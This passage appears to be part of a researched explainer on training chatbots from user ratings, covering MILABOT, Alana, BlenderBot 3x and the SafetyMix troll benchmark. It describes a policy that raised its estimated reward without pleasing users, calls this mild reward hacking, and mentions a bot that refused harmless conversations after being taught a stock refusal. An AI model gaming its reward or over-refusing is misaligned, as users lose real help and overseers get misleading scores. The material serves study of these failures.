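2. Pick at random a real conversation whose latest message is of that type.
3. Let the policy choose a reply, and reward it with the label a crowdworker would probably give, on a scale from −2 (very poor) to 2 (excellent).
4. Predict the type of message the user would send next, and return to step 2.

A simulated conversation could therefore jump from rabbits to a film that a different user had mentioned. The simulation imitated how users' moods and intentions changed from turn to turn but ignored the topic. The predictions in step 4 were also rough, leaving about as much uncertainty as a choice among 19.5 equally likely types, compared with 23.9 for predictions based only on how common each type was.

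The policy learned through *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-term value of each possible reply:

Q(h, a) = r + γ × max Q(h′, a′)

The value of a reply is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best reply on the next turn, where γ is a discount factor. The team tried γ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Even at 0.5, a reward three turns later counts an eighth as much as an immediate one, so the policy could plan only a few turns ahead.

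That short horizon also limited the errors a crude simulator could cause. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) later generalised the method in *The Bottleneck Simulator* and proved upper bounds on the error in its estimates. One bound multiplies the simulator's error by γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This multiplier is 0.12 when γ is 0.1, 2 when γ is 0.5, and 90 when γ is 0.9.

They also found that the 60 types were too crude for choosing replies. A policy given only the type of message averaged 1.85 on the crowdworkers' scale, worse than the hand-written rule. The Q-learning policy avoided this problem because it received the full text of whichever conversation the simulator had picked.

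### Three tests on Alexa users

Between July 29 and August 6, 2017, the team A/B tested six policies, each with about 200 users. Length in this table counts messages from both sides, and noun phrases are a rough measure of how specific the bot's replies were.

| Policy | Average stars | Length | Noun phrases per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning in the simulator | 3.15 | 30.3 | 1.98 |
| REINFORCE on actual stars | 2.86 | 37.5 | 1.45 |
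| Hand-written rule | 2.86 | 31.8 | 1.05 |
| REINFORCE on predicted stars | 2.84 | 34.6 | 1.04 |
| Crowdworker labels only | 2.80 | 34.9 | 1.75 |
| Crowdworker labels adjusted to predicted stars | 2.74 | 27.8 | 1.50 |

The policy with the highest star rating had been trained on crowdworkers' judgements rather than star ratings. Training on actual star ratings did no better than a simple hand-written rule, and the policy adjusted to predicted star ratings came last.

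Q-learning's lead is less certain than the team's report suggests. The team found Q-learning significantly better than every other policy, but it used a one-tailed test, which counts differences in only one direction. Judging by the margins of error the team gives, the more usual two-tailed test would put the p-value for the gap between Q-learning and the hand-written rule at about 0.06. That figure isn't corrected for comparing Q-learning with five other policies, which makes a false positive more likely. Because the ratings varied so widely, the team would have needed about 420 users per policy to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.29 stars.

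It then ran two more tests with only the top two policies.

| Test in 2017 | Users per policy | Q-learning | REINFORCE on actual stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 – August 6 | about 200 | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| August 6 – 15 | about 600 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.12 |
| August 15 – 21 | about 300 | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |

(The longer report also gives a total of 800 ratings for the second test, which can't be right if each policy had 600 users. The short version gives 600 per policy, and the margins of error fit that number.)

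REINFORCE scored higher in the second test, and Q-learning scored slightly higher in the third. Neither difference was statistically significant. Across all three tests, Q-learning averages 3.00 stars and REINFORCE 3.02, so the advantage from the first test disappears.

The MILABOT team suggests that the audience had changed. The first test fell in the summer holidays, when more children were probably at home, and children might have enjoyed Q-learning's riskier replies while adults preferred safer ones. The swing between the first two tests is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, so a change like this may have happened. But the team didn't know its users' ages, only that many seemed young from their transcripts, and it didn't compare how children and adults had rated the two policies.

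The team still concludes that both policies were substantially better than all the others. For REINFORCE, this conclusion depends on comparing its scores from the later tests with the other policies' scores from the first, though the team warns that ratings from different periods aren't comparable. REINFORCE and the hand-written rule tied at 2.86 in the only test that included both.

MILABOT's best-known score, 3.15 in the first test, has a similar weakness. The report compares it with an average of 2.92 for all the teams in the semifinals, but the same policy also scored 2.92 in the second test, which had three times as many users per policy.

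These results don't show that crowdworkers' labels are a better reward than star ratings in general. The team had about 200,000 labels but only a few thousand ratings. The comparison was also confounded, because every learned policy started from the network trained on crowdworkers' labels. REINFORCE then adjusted the weights of only one layer, so even the policy trained on stars still depended mostly on those labels to pick good replies.

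### A drift toward safe replies

The policies differed more clearly in the replies they chose than in the star ratings they earned. REINFORCE strongly favoured Alicebot, whose template replies were among the safest and most generic available. Q-learning chose Alicebot much less often and used more facts, *Washington Post* comments and search results. In simulated conversations, Q-learning chose a fact 347 times when the crowdworker-trained policy would have chosen Alicebot.

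Because the policies shared a starting point, we can compare how each kind of training changed their replies. The crowdworker-trained network averaged 1.75 noun phrases per reply. The three policies the team then trained on actual or predicted stars averaged fewer, between 1.04 and 1.50, while the Q-learning policy averaged more, at 1.98. Replies from the star-trained policies also shared fewer words with the user's last message, which suggests that they stayed on topic less.

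The MILABOT team's explanation is that Q-learning was trained in a simulator, where the policy could try risky replies and learn how to recover when they failed. REINFORCE was trained only on recorded conversations, in which such recoveries were rare and the ratings noisy, so safe replies were the better choice.

The reward formula may have favored bland replies. A reply earned nothing if the user's next message was negative, but a happy response didn't increase its share of the rating. Bland replies seldom anger or delight anyone, so they would usually have kept their share.

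The importance weights are another possible cause. Before the live tests, the team used its old conversations to estimate how each policy would perform, multiplying the reward for each recorded reply by that reply's importance weight, c. REINFORCE had the highest estimated rating, at 2.45 stars, compared with 2.08 for Q-learning and 2.06 for the crowdworker-trained policy. It also had the longest estimated conversations, at 10.1 turns, compared with 8.3 and 8.2 for the other two.

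But REINFORCE's predicted advantage came from larger weights, not from choosing replies that had received more stars per turn. Dividing the stars by the turns gives 0.24 for REINFORCE and 0.25 for each of the others. A policy gets larger weights by becoming more likely to repeat what the earlier bots had said, and because no reward was negative, repeating them could only raise the estimate. If the earlier bots had relied on safe replies, this would have pushed REINFORCE toward safe replies too. The team warns that the estimate is biased and that REINFORCE was the only policy trained to maximise it.

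If that is what happened, it was a mild case of reward hacking, since the policy would have raised its estimated reward without pleasing users any more. The live results are consistent with this. The team had predicted that REINFORCE would beat the crowdworker-trained policy by 0.39 stars, but in the first test the margin was 0.06.

REINFORCE's bland replies didn't clearly lower its star ratings, though, and policies with more specific replies weren't always rated higher. The crowdworker-trained policy gave the second most specific replies of the six but scored below the hand-written rule, which was one of the blandest.

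The team took REINFORCE's long conversations in the first test as a sign that people found them highly engaging. But users' messages were negative slightly more often with REINFORCE than with Q-learning (6.3% against 5.4%), and the team suspected that some users were repeating themselves in the hope of a better answer. The difference in length could have been due to chance, and in the third test Q-learning had the longer conversations.

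### Alana gave every reply the full rating

The team behind Alana, a 2017 finalist from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, dealt with the credit problem more simply. Alana also had several smaller bots that proposed replies, and a "ranker" that chose between them when none took priority. *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team trained the first version of the ranker on ratings. They counted every reply from a conversation with four or five stars as a good example and every reply from a conversation with one or two stars as a bad one, and ignored conversations in between.

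This is cruder than MILABOT's formula but avoids two of its problems. A reply from a one-star conversation counts against similar replies instead of slightly in their favour, and a long five-star conversation doesn't lose credit for being long.

The ranker was trained on about 60,000 examples collected over a month. On newer examples, it classified them correctly as good or bad 69% of the time. The team then tested it on Alexa users alongside a hand-written ranker, which favoured replies that asked questions or mentioned the same people and places as the user, and marked down dull or repetitive ones. The trained ranker averaged 3.28 stars over 272 conversations, and the hand-written one averaged 3.26 over 191.

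Papaioannou and colleagues conclude that training on customers' feedback can keep improving the system, but a difference of 0.02 stars can't support that conclusion. If Alana's ratings varied about as much as those of other socialbots, reliably testing a difference that small would take more than 75,000 ratings for each ranker.

The team later built a neural ranker and compared two ways of training it. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) trained one version on ratings and another on conversation length, using 500,000 examples for each. For the second version, they used replies from long conversations as good examples and replies from short ones as bad examples. As before, each reply got the score of its whole conversation. They assumed that most replies in a good conversation are good, and that with enough conversations the best and worst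 replies would stand out.

Length was a practical measure because it was available for every conversation, while users had rated only about half of Alana's more than 200,000 conversations. Before using it, Shalyminov and colleagues removed the longest 5% of conversations, because in some of them users had repeated themselves over and over. They also removed conversations with fewer than three turns, which people had often started by accident.

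The team's case for conversation length rests partly on a correlation that is weaker evidence than it seems. Length was almost unrelated to ratings (a correlation of 0.11), but it had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of turns in which users praised the bot. Some correlation is bound to appear, because a longer conversation gives users more chances to praise the bot. It also gives them more chances to complain, and length had a correlation of 0.49 with negative feedback.

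To test the rankers, the team collected 24,982 replies that users had followed with remarks like "that's pretty cool" or "you're funny". They paired each one with a random reply from the rest of the data and checked how often the rankers scored the praised reply higher, which guessing would do half the time.

| Ranker | Trained on | Praised reply ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | – | 47.8% |
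| Linear | length | 74.2% |
| Linear | ratings | 77.3% |
| Neural | length | 82.4% |
| Neural | ratings | 84.7% |

With equal amounts of data, ratings worked slightly better than length for both kinds of ranker. When Shalyminov and colleagues gave the neural ranker up to twice as many examples labelled by length, it reached 87%. They conclude that length can replace ratings, which are harder to collect.

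However, the test was easier than ranking replies in a live conversation. A random reply from another conversation often makes no sense in context, while a live ranker has to choose among replies that were all written for the same point in the conversation. Praise also reflects an immediate reaction, so a ranker could score well by favouring jokes and fun facts, regardless of their effect on the rest of the conversation.

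The hand-written ranker's result is a reason for caution about this test. It scored slightly below chance, almost 30 percentage points behind the linear ranker trained on ratings. Yet when the team had tried the hand-written ranker and an earlier version of that linear ranker with Alexa users, the two received practically the same star ratings.

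## How were thumbs up and thumbs down used to train BlenderBot?

Unlike the Alexa Prize teams, Meta didn't have to divide a rating among many replies, because users of the BlenderBot 3 site gave each thumbs up or thumbs down to a single message. But users rated few messages, and a thumbs down showed that a reply was unwelcome without showing what the bot should have said.

BlenderBot 3x (2023) was Meta's attempt to learn from the thumbs up and thumbs down after the conversations had ended. Meta trained a reward model on the ratings users gave from August 5 to November 17, 2022, together with labels from crowdworkers. The reward model then labelled the messages that nobody had rated, and Meta trained a new version of the chatbot on the resulting data.

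### What paid testers had already shown

Researchers at Stanford and Facebook (now Meta) had already trained a chatbot on users' reactions without thumbs ratings. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that predicted from a user's latest message whether they were satisfied. If they seemed satisfied, the bot saved that message as an example of what a human would say at that point. If they seemed unhappy, it apologised, asked what it should have said, and saved the answer.

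The researchers periodically retrained the bot on what it had saved, then tested whether it could pick a human's actual reply out of 20 candidates. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.7% for a bot that started with 20,000 examples of people talking to each other, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% for one that started with 131,000. Complaints were more useful per example, since 20,000 answers to "what should I have said?" helped about as much as 60,000 messages from people who seemed satisfied.

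Hancock and colleagues found that training the bot on its own replies lowered its accuracy from 44.7% to 39.0%. When they kept only the replies that seemed to have satisfied people, accuracy still fell, to 40.4%. BlenderBot 3x later learned more successfully from its predecessor's replies, though Meta judged it by different tests.

Facebook's testers were crowdworkers. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), a larger study with the same lead author as the BlenderBot 3x report, also compared several kinds of feedback from crowdworkers. In that study, each crowdworker chose a task, such as finding healthy recipes, and discussed it with a chatbot, usually one that could search the internet. After every reply, they marked it good or bad. If it was bad, they explained why, said whether the fault lay in the search query, the use of the results or something else, and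 supplied a correction.

The researchers trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and another Meta bot called SeeKeR, on different parts of this feedback. Crowdworkers then talked to the new versions and again marked each reply.

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments in the crowdworkers' own words | 37.0% | 51.3% |
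| Good/bad labels, with the best method tested | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by crowdworkers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that went wrong | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to steps, plus good/bad labels | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Good/bad labels, the closest thing here to thumbs, helped even on their own, but they didn't improve the final rating out of five that crowdworkers gave each conversation. With labels alone, that rating fell from 3.09 to 3.07 for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR. Xu and colleagues say that feedback improved every measure, but these two results contradict that.

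Detailed corrections worked best, but paid crowdworkers wrote them. The researchers thought that asking unpaid users for so much detail might put them off, and that lighter feedback might suit the public better. For BlenderBot 3x, Meta therefore used weaker signals, the public's thumbs up and thumbs down and the reasons people chose from the menu, and left their written criticisms for other work.

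### What a thumb tells a learner

Meta checked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by having three crowdworkers judge each of several thousand messages from the site and taking the majority view. Xu and colleagues give the results by type of feedback in their report on BlenderBot 3x.

| User's feedback on the message | Messages on the site | Crowdworkers judged it good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
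| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumb down, other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumb down, "nonsensical" | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumb down, "inappropriate" | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumb down, "off topic" | 21,584 | 38.4% |

A thumbs up adds little information, since most messages were good anyway. There were 4.7 good messages for every bad one among unrated messages and 8.7 among liked messages, so a thumbs up nearly doubles the odds that a message is good. An "off topic" complaint cuts those odds by a factor of more than seven.

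But training that treated every thumbs down as a sign of a bad reply would often penalize replies that crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with. Crowdworkers judged about 49% of the disliked messages to be good, weighted by how common each complaint was. Users' thumbs matched crowdworkers' judgments on roughly 70% of the rated messages overall, compared with about 49% expected if the two were unrelated.

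Some of the disagreement must come from careless or dishonest users, but the crowdworkers could also be wrong. The "nonsensical" button also covered incorrect replies, so a user who knew the bot had got a fact wrong might have pressed it, while a crowdworker saw a sensible sentence. A user might also dislike a polite question because he had already answered it in earlier chats. "Off topic" is easier to check from a transcript, which may be why crowdworkers agreed with that complaint most often.

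The reason a user picked is therefore worth keeping. Training could give more weight to "off topic" than to "nonsensical", and little to "other". The reward model for BlenderBot 3x labeled each message only as good or bad.

### Building the reward model

The reward model was a classifier with 400 million parameters. Xu and colleagues trained versions of it on different labels and tested them on messages that three crowdworkers had all labeled the same way.

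| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 thumbs from the public | 80.7% |
| The same thumbs, without those of users who seemed unreliable | 82.0% |
| 22,928 crowdworker labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworker labels and cleaned thumbs | 89.2% |
| Crowdworker labels, all thumbs and existing safety datasets | 87.5% |

(Each set of thumbs and crowdworker labels includes the 16% that Meta held back for tuning and testing.)

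Crowdworkers judged about 69% of all the messages they labelled to be good, so a model that labelled every message good might have scored near that, depending on the mix in the test. The model trained only on thumbs did clearly better. Its labels may also have matched the crowdworkers' more often than users' thumbs did, since a model trained on many noisy labels can average out some of their random errors. However, the two comparisons used different messages, and the test left out those on which crowdworkers disagreed.

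With only 1,931 of the crowdworkers' labels, the reward model reached 82.5% accuracy, higher than with about 80,000 thumbs. Each label typically combined three people's judgements, so one paid judgement was worth at least 14 thumbs. Adding the thumbs to those 1,931 labels raised accuracy to 83.8%. With about 7,700 crowdworker labels, accuracy was about the same with the thumbs (87.0%) as without them (87.1%).

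This comparison favours the crowdworkers' labels, though, because crowdworkers' opinions were also used to score the reward models. A model that predicted the public's opinions perfectly would still be marked wrong wherever the public and the crowdworkers disagree. A fairer comparison would also have tested each version on thumbs that weren't used to train it, but the report gives no such result. The figures show that thumbs are a poor way to predict crowdworkers' judgments, but not that crowdworkers' labels are a better guide to what users want.

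For its standard reward model, Meta chose the version that included safety datasets. It was slightly worse than the most accurate version at telling good messages from bad ones, but much better at recognising unsafe messages (98.2% correct, against 87.6%). The reward behind BlenderBot 3x therefore combined the opinions of the public and crowdworkers with separate judgements about safety.

### Learning from a bad example

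A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ordinary training makes each token in the training text more probable, which suits replies that people liked. For replies that people disliked, training has to make the tokens less probable, but it also needs replacements for them, and a thumbs down doesn't provide any.

Shuster and colleagues had expected to use Director, which adds a second output to the model to steer it away from bad tokens. For BlenderBot 3x, Meta instead used the Cringe loss, which keeps the model's design and changes only the "loss", the number that training tries to reduce. A bad response doesn't show what the model should have said instead, so Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, take an alternative from the model itself.

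For a good reply, the loss for each token is the usual one:

L_good = −log p(x | context)

Here p is the probability the model gives token x after everything before it. The loss gets smaller as this probability rises.

For each token in a bad reply, the method looks at the tokens the model considers most likely at that point, leaves out the bad one, and draws one of the others at random, favouring the more likely ones. It then compares the two:

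L_bad = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

The model's score for the bad token is s⁻, and its score for the alternative is s⁺. Training reduces this loss by lowering s⁻ and raising s⁺. If s⁻ is 3 and s⁺ is 2, the loss is 1.31. If training changes s⁻ to 1 and s⁺ to 3, the loss falls to 0.13. The size of the gradient for each score also falls, from 0.73 to 0.12, so training has little further effect once the bad token scores well below the alternative.

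The full loss adds the two parts, with a weight α that controls how much the bad examples count:

L = L_good + α × L_bad

The alternative is a token to which the model already gave a high probability, but it isn't necessarily a good one, so the method depends on the model being fairly competent to begin with. The method also penalises every token in a disliked reply, although a single wrong name may have spoiled an otherwise good sentence. The Alexa teams had a similar problem dividing credit among replies rather than tokens.

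Training can go through several rounds. After each one, the model writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the next round includes them. The new labels are useful because an improved model makes different mistakes from the old one, and the original user ratings don't cover those mistakes.

Before BlenderBot 3x, Adolphs and colleagues had tried the Cringe loss on the crowdworkers' good/bad labels from the 2022 feedback study. They measured F1, the word overlap between the bot's replies and replies written by people. F1 rose from 14.9 to 17.8, but an older way of training on bad examples reached 17.5 with the same data, so the Cringe loss was at best slightly better. Extra rounds didn't raise its average. The experiments also assumed that the labels were honest, which Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge would not be a safe assumption with the public.

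### What the thumbs contributed

Xu and colleagues tested their options on the small, 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. They scored each new model's replies with the reward model and also measured their F1 overlap with replies written by members of the research lab. Every row in this table except the top one includes some extra public dialogue datasets.

| Data from the BlenderBot site added to training | Reward model's score | F1 |
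|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot 3) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| None, with the public datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All the users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All the bot's messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Only bot messages with a thumb | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Bot messages labelled by a reward model trained on thumbs | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Bot messages that the standard reward model called good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
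| Bot messages that it called good or bad | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, after two rounds | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Training the bot to imitate messages from the public made it worse, although imitating satisfied crowdworkers had helped in the 2019 study. On the open site, crowdworkers judged only 66.3% of the users' messages good, compared with 83.1% of the bot's.

Training BlenderBot directly on the thumbs helped little. It raised the reward model's score for the bot's replies by about two points and lowered their overlap with human replies. Labels from a reward model trained on the same thumbs helped much more, because the model could label all of the bot's nearly 2.8 million messages, about 29 times as many as had thumbs in the training data. The model may also have corrected some mistaken thumbs.

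How much of the benefit came from the public depends on the measure. By the reward model's score, the reward model trained on thumbs achieved almost nine tenths of the standard reward model's one-round gain over the model that had only the public datasets. By F1, it achieved only about two fifths. The value of bad examples is just as unclear. Adding them to the good ones hardly changed the reward model's score (90.3% to 90.4%) but produced most of the gain in F1. Xu and colleagues give no margins of error for either measure, and F1 is crude for small talk because an excellent reply can share hardly any words with another person's reply.

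The report's text gives the score for the model trained in two rounds as 90.4%, but the table gives 94.5%. The text is probably wrong, since 90.4% is the table's figure for a single round and the F1 is 17.76 in both the text and the table.

Even 94.5% would be weak evidence that the chatbot had improved, because the reward model had also picked the training examples. Training pushes a chatbot towards whatever its reward model scores highly, including responses that are scored highly by mistake. If the reward model doesn't penalise repetition, for example, a chatbot can become more repetitive without its score falling. When Meta trained the large version, the reward model missed repeated phrases and faulty punctuation, and the team had to add rules to catch them.

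The result for the thumbs-only reward model is a little more convincing because a different reward model did the scoring, although its training data included the same thumbs. Adolphs and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a chatbot to give safe answers to toxic messages. They used the same classifier to label the training examples and to measure the rise in safe replies from 59.4% to 99.9%. They then checked the result with Perspective API, a separate toxicity detector, and their method also scored better on that.

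The blended reward didn't make BlenderBot safer, even though safety was part of it. In the most hostile conversations, 59.8% of the retrained small model's replies were safe, compared with 64.2% for the original. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model included too many other qualities, and that some of the good examples contained unsafe replies.

The researchers had to teach safety separately. Punishing unsafe replies with the Cringe loss didn't work on its own. The bot often became incoherent, perhaps because it had no examples of what to say instead. Teaching it a stock refusal made it refuse too often. The best results came from varying the refusals so that they mentioned the topic, and also punishing the bot for refusing in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations then rose to 99.6%, with no loss in the reward model's score. But here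 too, the classifier used to find the unsafe training examples was also used to measure the results.

### Did people prefer BlenderBot 3x?

Meta then trained the full 175-billion-parameter model in three rounds, using the reward model and an updated safety classifier to label messages. After the first round, Meta ignored any message for which the reward model's confidence was below 80%. It also threw out positive examples from users who had sent unsafe messages.

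For the main evaluation, Meta took 213 conversations from the site that it hadn't used to train the reward model, left out any with unsafe content, and had each version of the bot write replies. Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the original model's replies to be good. The share rose to 88.7% after one round of training, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three.

That is much better evidence than the reward model's score. Even if each conversation had supplied only one reply per model, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 500 tries. But these judges followed the same instructions as the crowdworkers whose labels had improved the reward model's accuracy the most, so the result shows that BlenderBot 3x had got better at meeting the crowdworkers' standard in conversations without trouble.

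In 957 conversations on the site, members of the public gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages, compared with 2.12% for the original, and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. Thumbs up made up 71% of the ratings for BlenderBot 3x and 57% for the original. Xu and colleagues don't mention assigning users to the two models at random, and a few enthusiastic users can account for many of the ratings. The drop in thumbs down is small enough to be due to chance.

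Users and crowdworkers also disagreed about whether nonsensical replies had become less common. Crowdworkers found fewer than before (2.5%, down from 4.6%), while users complained of them slightly more often (0.52%, up from 0.38%). Both groups found fewer replies off topic or inappropriate. The users' complaints are too rare to support firm conclusions. If these conversations were as long as most on the site, users reported only about a dozen messages in total as inappropriate.

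Neither evaluation shows how much of the improvement came from the thumbs. BlenderBot 3x also had the crowdworkers' labels, extra safety data and hand-written rules, and Meta didn't train a large version without the thumbs. A reward model trained on thumbs alone helped the small models. But the accuracy tests suggest that the thumbs added little to the final reward model, which also had nearly 23,000 crowdworker labels.

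Meta's later work on its commercial chatbots still predicted users' reactions but gave these predictions a smaller role. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, cite BlenderBot 3x as a precedent, but they replaced thumbs with heart emojis, dropped most of the filtering, and used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, found users' signals noisy even after heavy filtering and made the preferences of trained annotators their main reward. They also tried predicting thumbs down, but kept only the predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up and whether the user would continue the conversation, which they used to help select training examples.

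## Can a chatbot learn from users when some of them are trolls?

Researchers often call users trolls if they insult a chatbot, try to get it to say something offensive, or deliberately give it the wrong thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but these behaviors have different effects. Toxic talk harms a chatbot that learns by imitating its users, and false feedback corrupts the reward. Provocation can be useful because it exposes a chatbot's weak spots, as long as somebody labels the replies honestly.

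A rude user can still give honest feedback. Meta's safety filter checked users' messages as well as BlenderBot 3's replies, and when it flagged a user's message, the bot changed the subject. So a user who swore at the bot and then marked its reply "off topic" was labeling the reply correctly.

### How many conversations were hostile?

Xu and colleagues called a BlenderBot 3 conversation "adversarial" if the site's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and "standard" otherwise. This made 26% of the conversations adversarial, which they round up to 30% in their introduction. They call the cut-off "relatively arbitrary", and the adversarial share depends heavily on it. A 2% cut-off makes 42% of the conversations adversarial, and a 1% cut-off makes 47% adversarial.

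The average conversation had about 23 messages, so it took two flagged messages to make it adversarial. In a conversation with fewer than 20, one was enough. The classifier also made many mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines how many unsafe messages a classifier catches with how many of its alarms are correct, it scored 51 on data from the site. A later version trained on that data scored 98. (The test was hard on the older classifier, because any unsafe bot message that had reached a user was one it had already missed.)

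The two groups did differ, though. Crowdworkers judged 23.0% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 4.8% in standard ones.

Hostility also depended on who had heard about the site. The visitors Meta attracted with a small advertising campaign before the launch were much less hostile. After the launch brought news coverage and social media posts, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues think design matters too, and mention LIGHT, a text adventure game in which players earned points for staying in character and mostly behaved well.

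### Did hostile users give false feedback?

When BlenderBot 3 launched, crowdworkers disagreed with 30% of a sample of users' thumbs up. Shuster and colleagues said they would investigate whether adversarial users were responsible. Later data suggest that these users were only a small part of the problem.

Crowdworkers judged 80.9% of the liked messages in adversarial conversations to be good, compared with 91.7% in standard ones. The 80.9% is weak evidence that most of the thumbs up were sincere, because crowdworkers also approved of 76.6% of the unrated messages in adversarial conversations, so people pressing the button at random would have done almost as well. A thumbs up doubled the odds that a message was good in a standard conversation, but raised them by only about 30% in an adversarial one.

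The thumbs-down ratings are better evidence that users were sincere. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers judged only 35.6% of the messages marked "off topic" to be good, close to the 38.8% in standard conversations. If users had been reversing their ratings on purpose, the messages they marked down would have been better than average. Across thumbs up and thumbs down together, users agreed with crowdworkers on about 67% of rated messages in adversarial conversations and 72% in standard ones, compared with about 50% expected by chance in both. Hostile users also rated fewer messages, so their share of the training data was smaller than their share of the conversations.

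Sincere feedback can still teach a chatbot to do harm. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real case where a user responded positively after getting a chatbot to give replies that its safety training should have prevented. A filter for false feedback isn't designed to remove that approval, since the user probably meant it.

### A test with simulated trolls

The damage from false feedback on a public website is hard to measure because nobody knows for certain which ratings are false. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with SafetyMix, a benchmark that combines real messages with simulated users. The task is to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages when some of its training labels are wrong. This is simpler than training a chatbot, but BlenderBot 3x's reward model was also a classifier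 trained partly on users' labels.

The messages were drawn from 30,000 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier study. Half were ordinary, and half were meant to fool a classifier, for example by being offensive without using a swear word. Each simulated user supplied about ten labelled messages, so the training set of only 200 messages represented about 20 users. In the main tests, half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the rest were trolls of a single kind.

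Ju and colleagues compared several ways of removing bad labels. The simplest one filters by example:

1. Divide the training messages into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a classifier on the others, and have it predict the labels of the part set aside. Repeat this for each part.
3. Remove every message whose predicted label differs from the user's label.
4. Train the final classifier on what remains.

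Step 2 is called *cross-validation*. It prevents the classifier from simply memorising a false label and then agreeing with it.

Filtering by user uses the same predictions to calculate how often they differ from each user's labels. If the share is above a threshold, the method removes all of that user's data. A third method does both, first removing users above the threshold and then any remaining labels that differ from the classifier's predictions.

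There is also a softer version, which gives each label a trust score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between f and g. Suppose a user labels a message safe, but the classifier gives that label a probability of only 0.3. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.6 if g is 0.9, and 0.25 if g is 0.2. If the cut-off is 0.5, the label is kept only in the first case, because the user has a good record.

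This table shows the final classifier's error rate. Safe and unsafe messages count equally, so guessing would give 50%. The "perfect filter" uses the benchmark's record of which data came from trolls.

| The other half of the users | No filter | Remove examples | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are helpers too | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
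| Do the same, with difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Label at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Send only difficult unsafe messages and label them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-based methods work best holds for the combined method but not for removing whole users, which did no better than removing single examples against most kinds of troll and did worse against some. A troll who reverses eight of ten labels still gets two right. Removing that user discards those two as well, and losing correct labels hurts when there are only 200.

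The combined method also removed a lot of good data. When trolls reversed their labels, it removed 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed came from trolls. When every user was a helper, the method did little harm, raising the error rate from 4% to 5%.

All of these filters depend on most labels being right. When half the users reverse 80% of their labels, 60% of all labels are still correct, so the classifier learns to label roughly correctly and the trolls stand out. If trolls supplied most of the labels, the classifier would learn from them instead, and the filter would remove helpers.

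No filter worked against the last kind of troll, which Ju and colleagues call a "gaslight troll". These trolls supply subtle insults and label them safe, and the training data contain no examples of such insults with the right label. Removing whole users raised the error rate to 38%, even though all the removed data had come from trolls. Ju and colleagues don't explain that result. They consider this kind of troll realistic, and a BlenderBot user could easily coax the bot into a veiled insult and then give it a thumbs up.

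### Trying the filters on real users

Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 messages that people sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response. An existing safety classifier then scored each message, either alone or with the sender's other messages taken into account. The classifier was better at finding the bad messages when it used the sender's other messages. This fits Shuster and colleagues' observation that users who sent one unsafe message were more likely to send others.

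But this experiment tested only whether the method could find bad messages. It included no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so it didn't measure how well the method finds false feedback. Crowdworkers could also mark a message bad for being off topic or making no sense, so a message marked bad didn't necessarily come from a troll.

For BlenderBot 3x's reward model, Meta filtered real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings according to who gave them, but accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The gain was much larger on SafetyMix, where the best filter cut the error rate from 31% to 12%.

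One likely reason is that the real data contained fewer deliberate lies than the benchmark. Another is that the filter had few ratings with which to judge each user. Conversations with any thumbs ratings had only two or three on average, whereas SafetyMix gave each simulated user about ten labels. If someone has left two ratings and the classifier disagrees with one, that person could be a troll, have made a mistake or have different taste.

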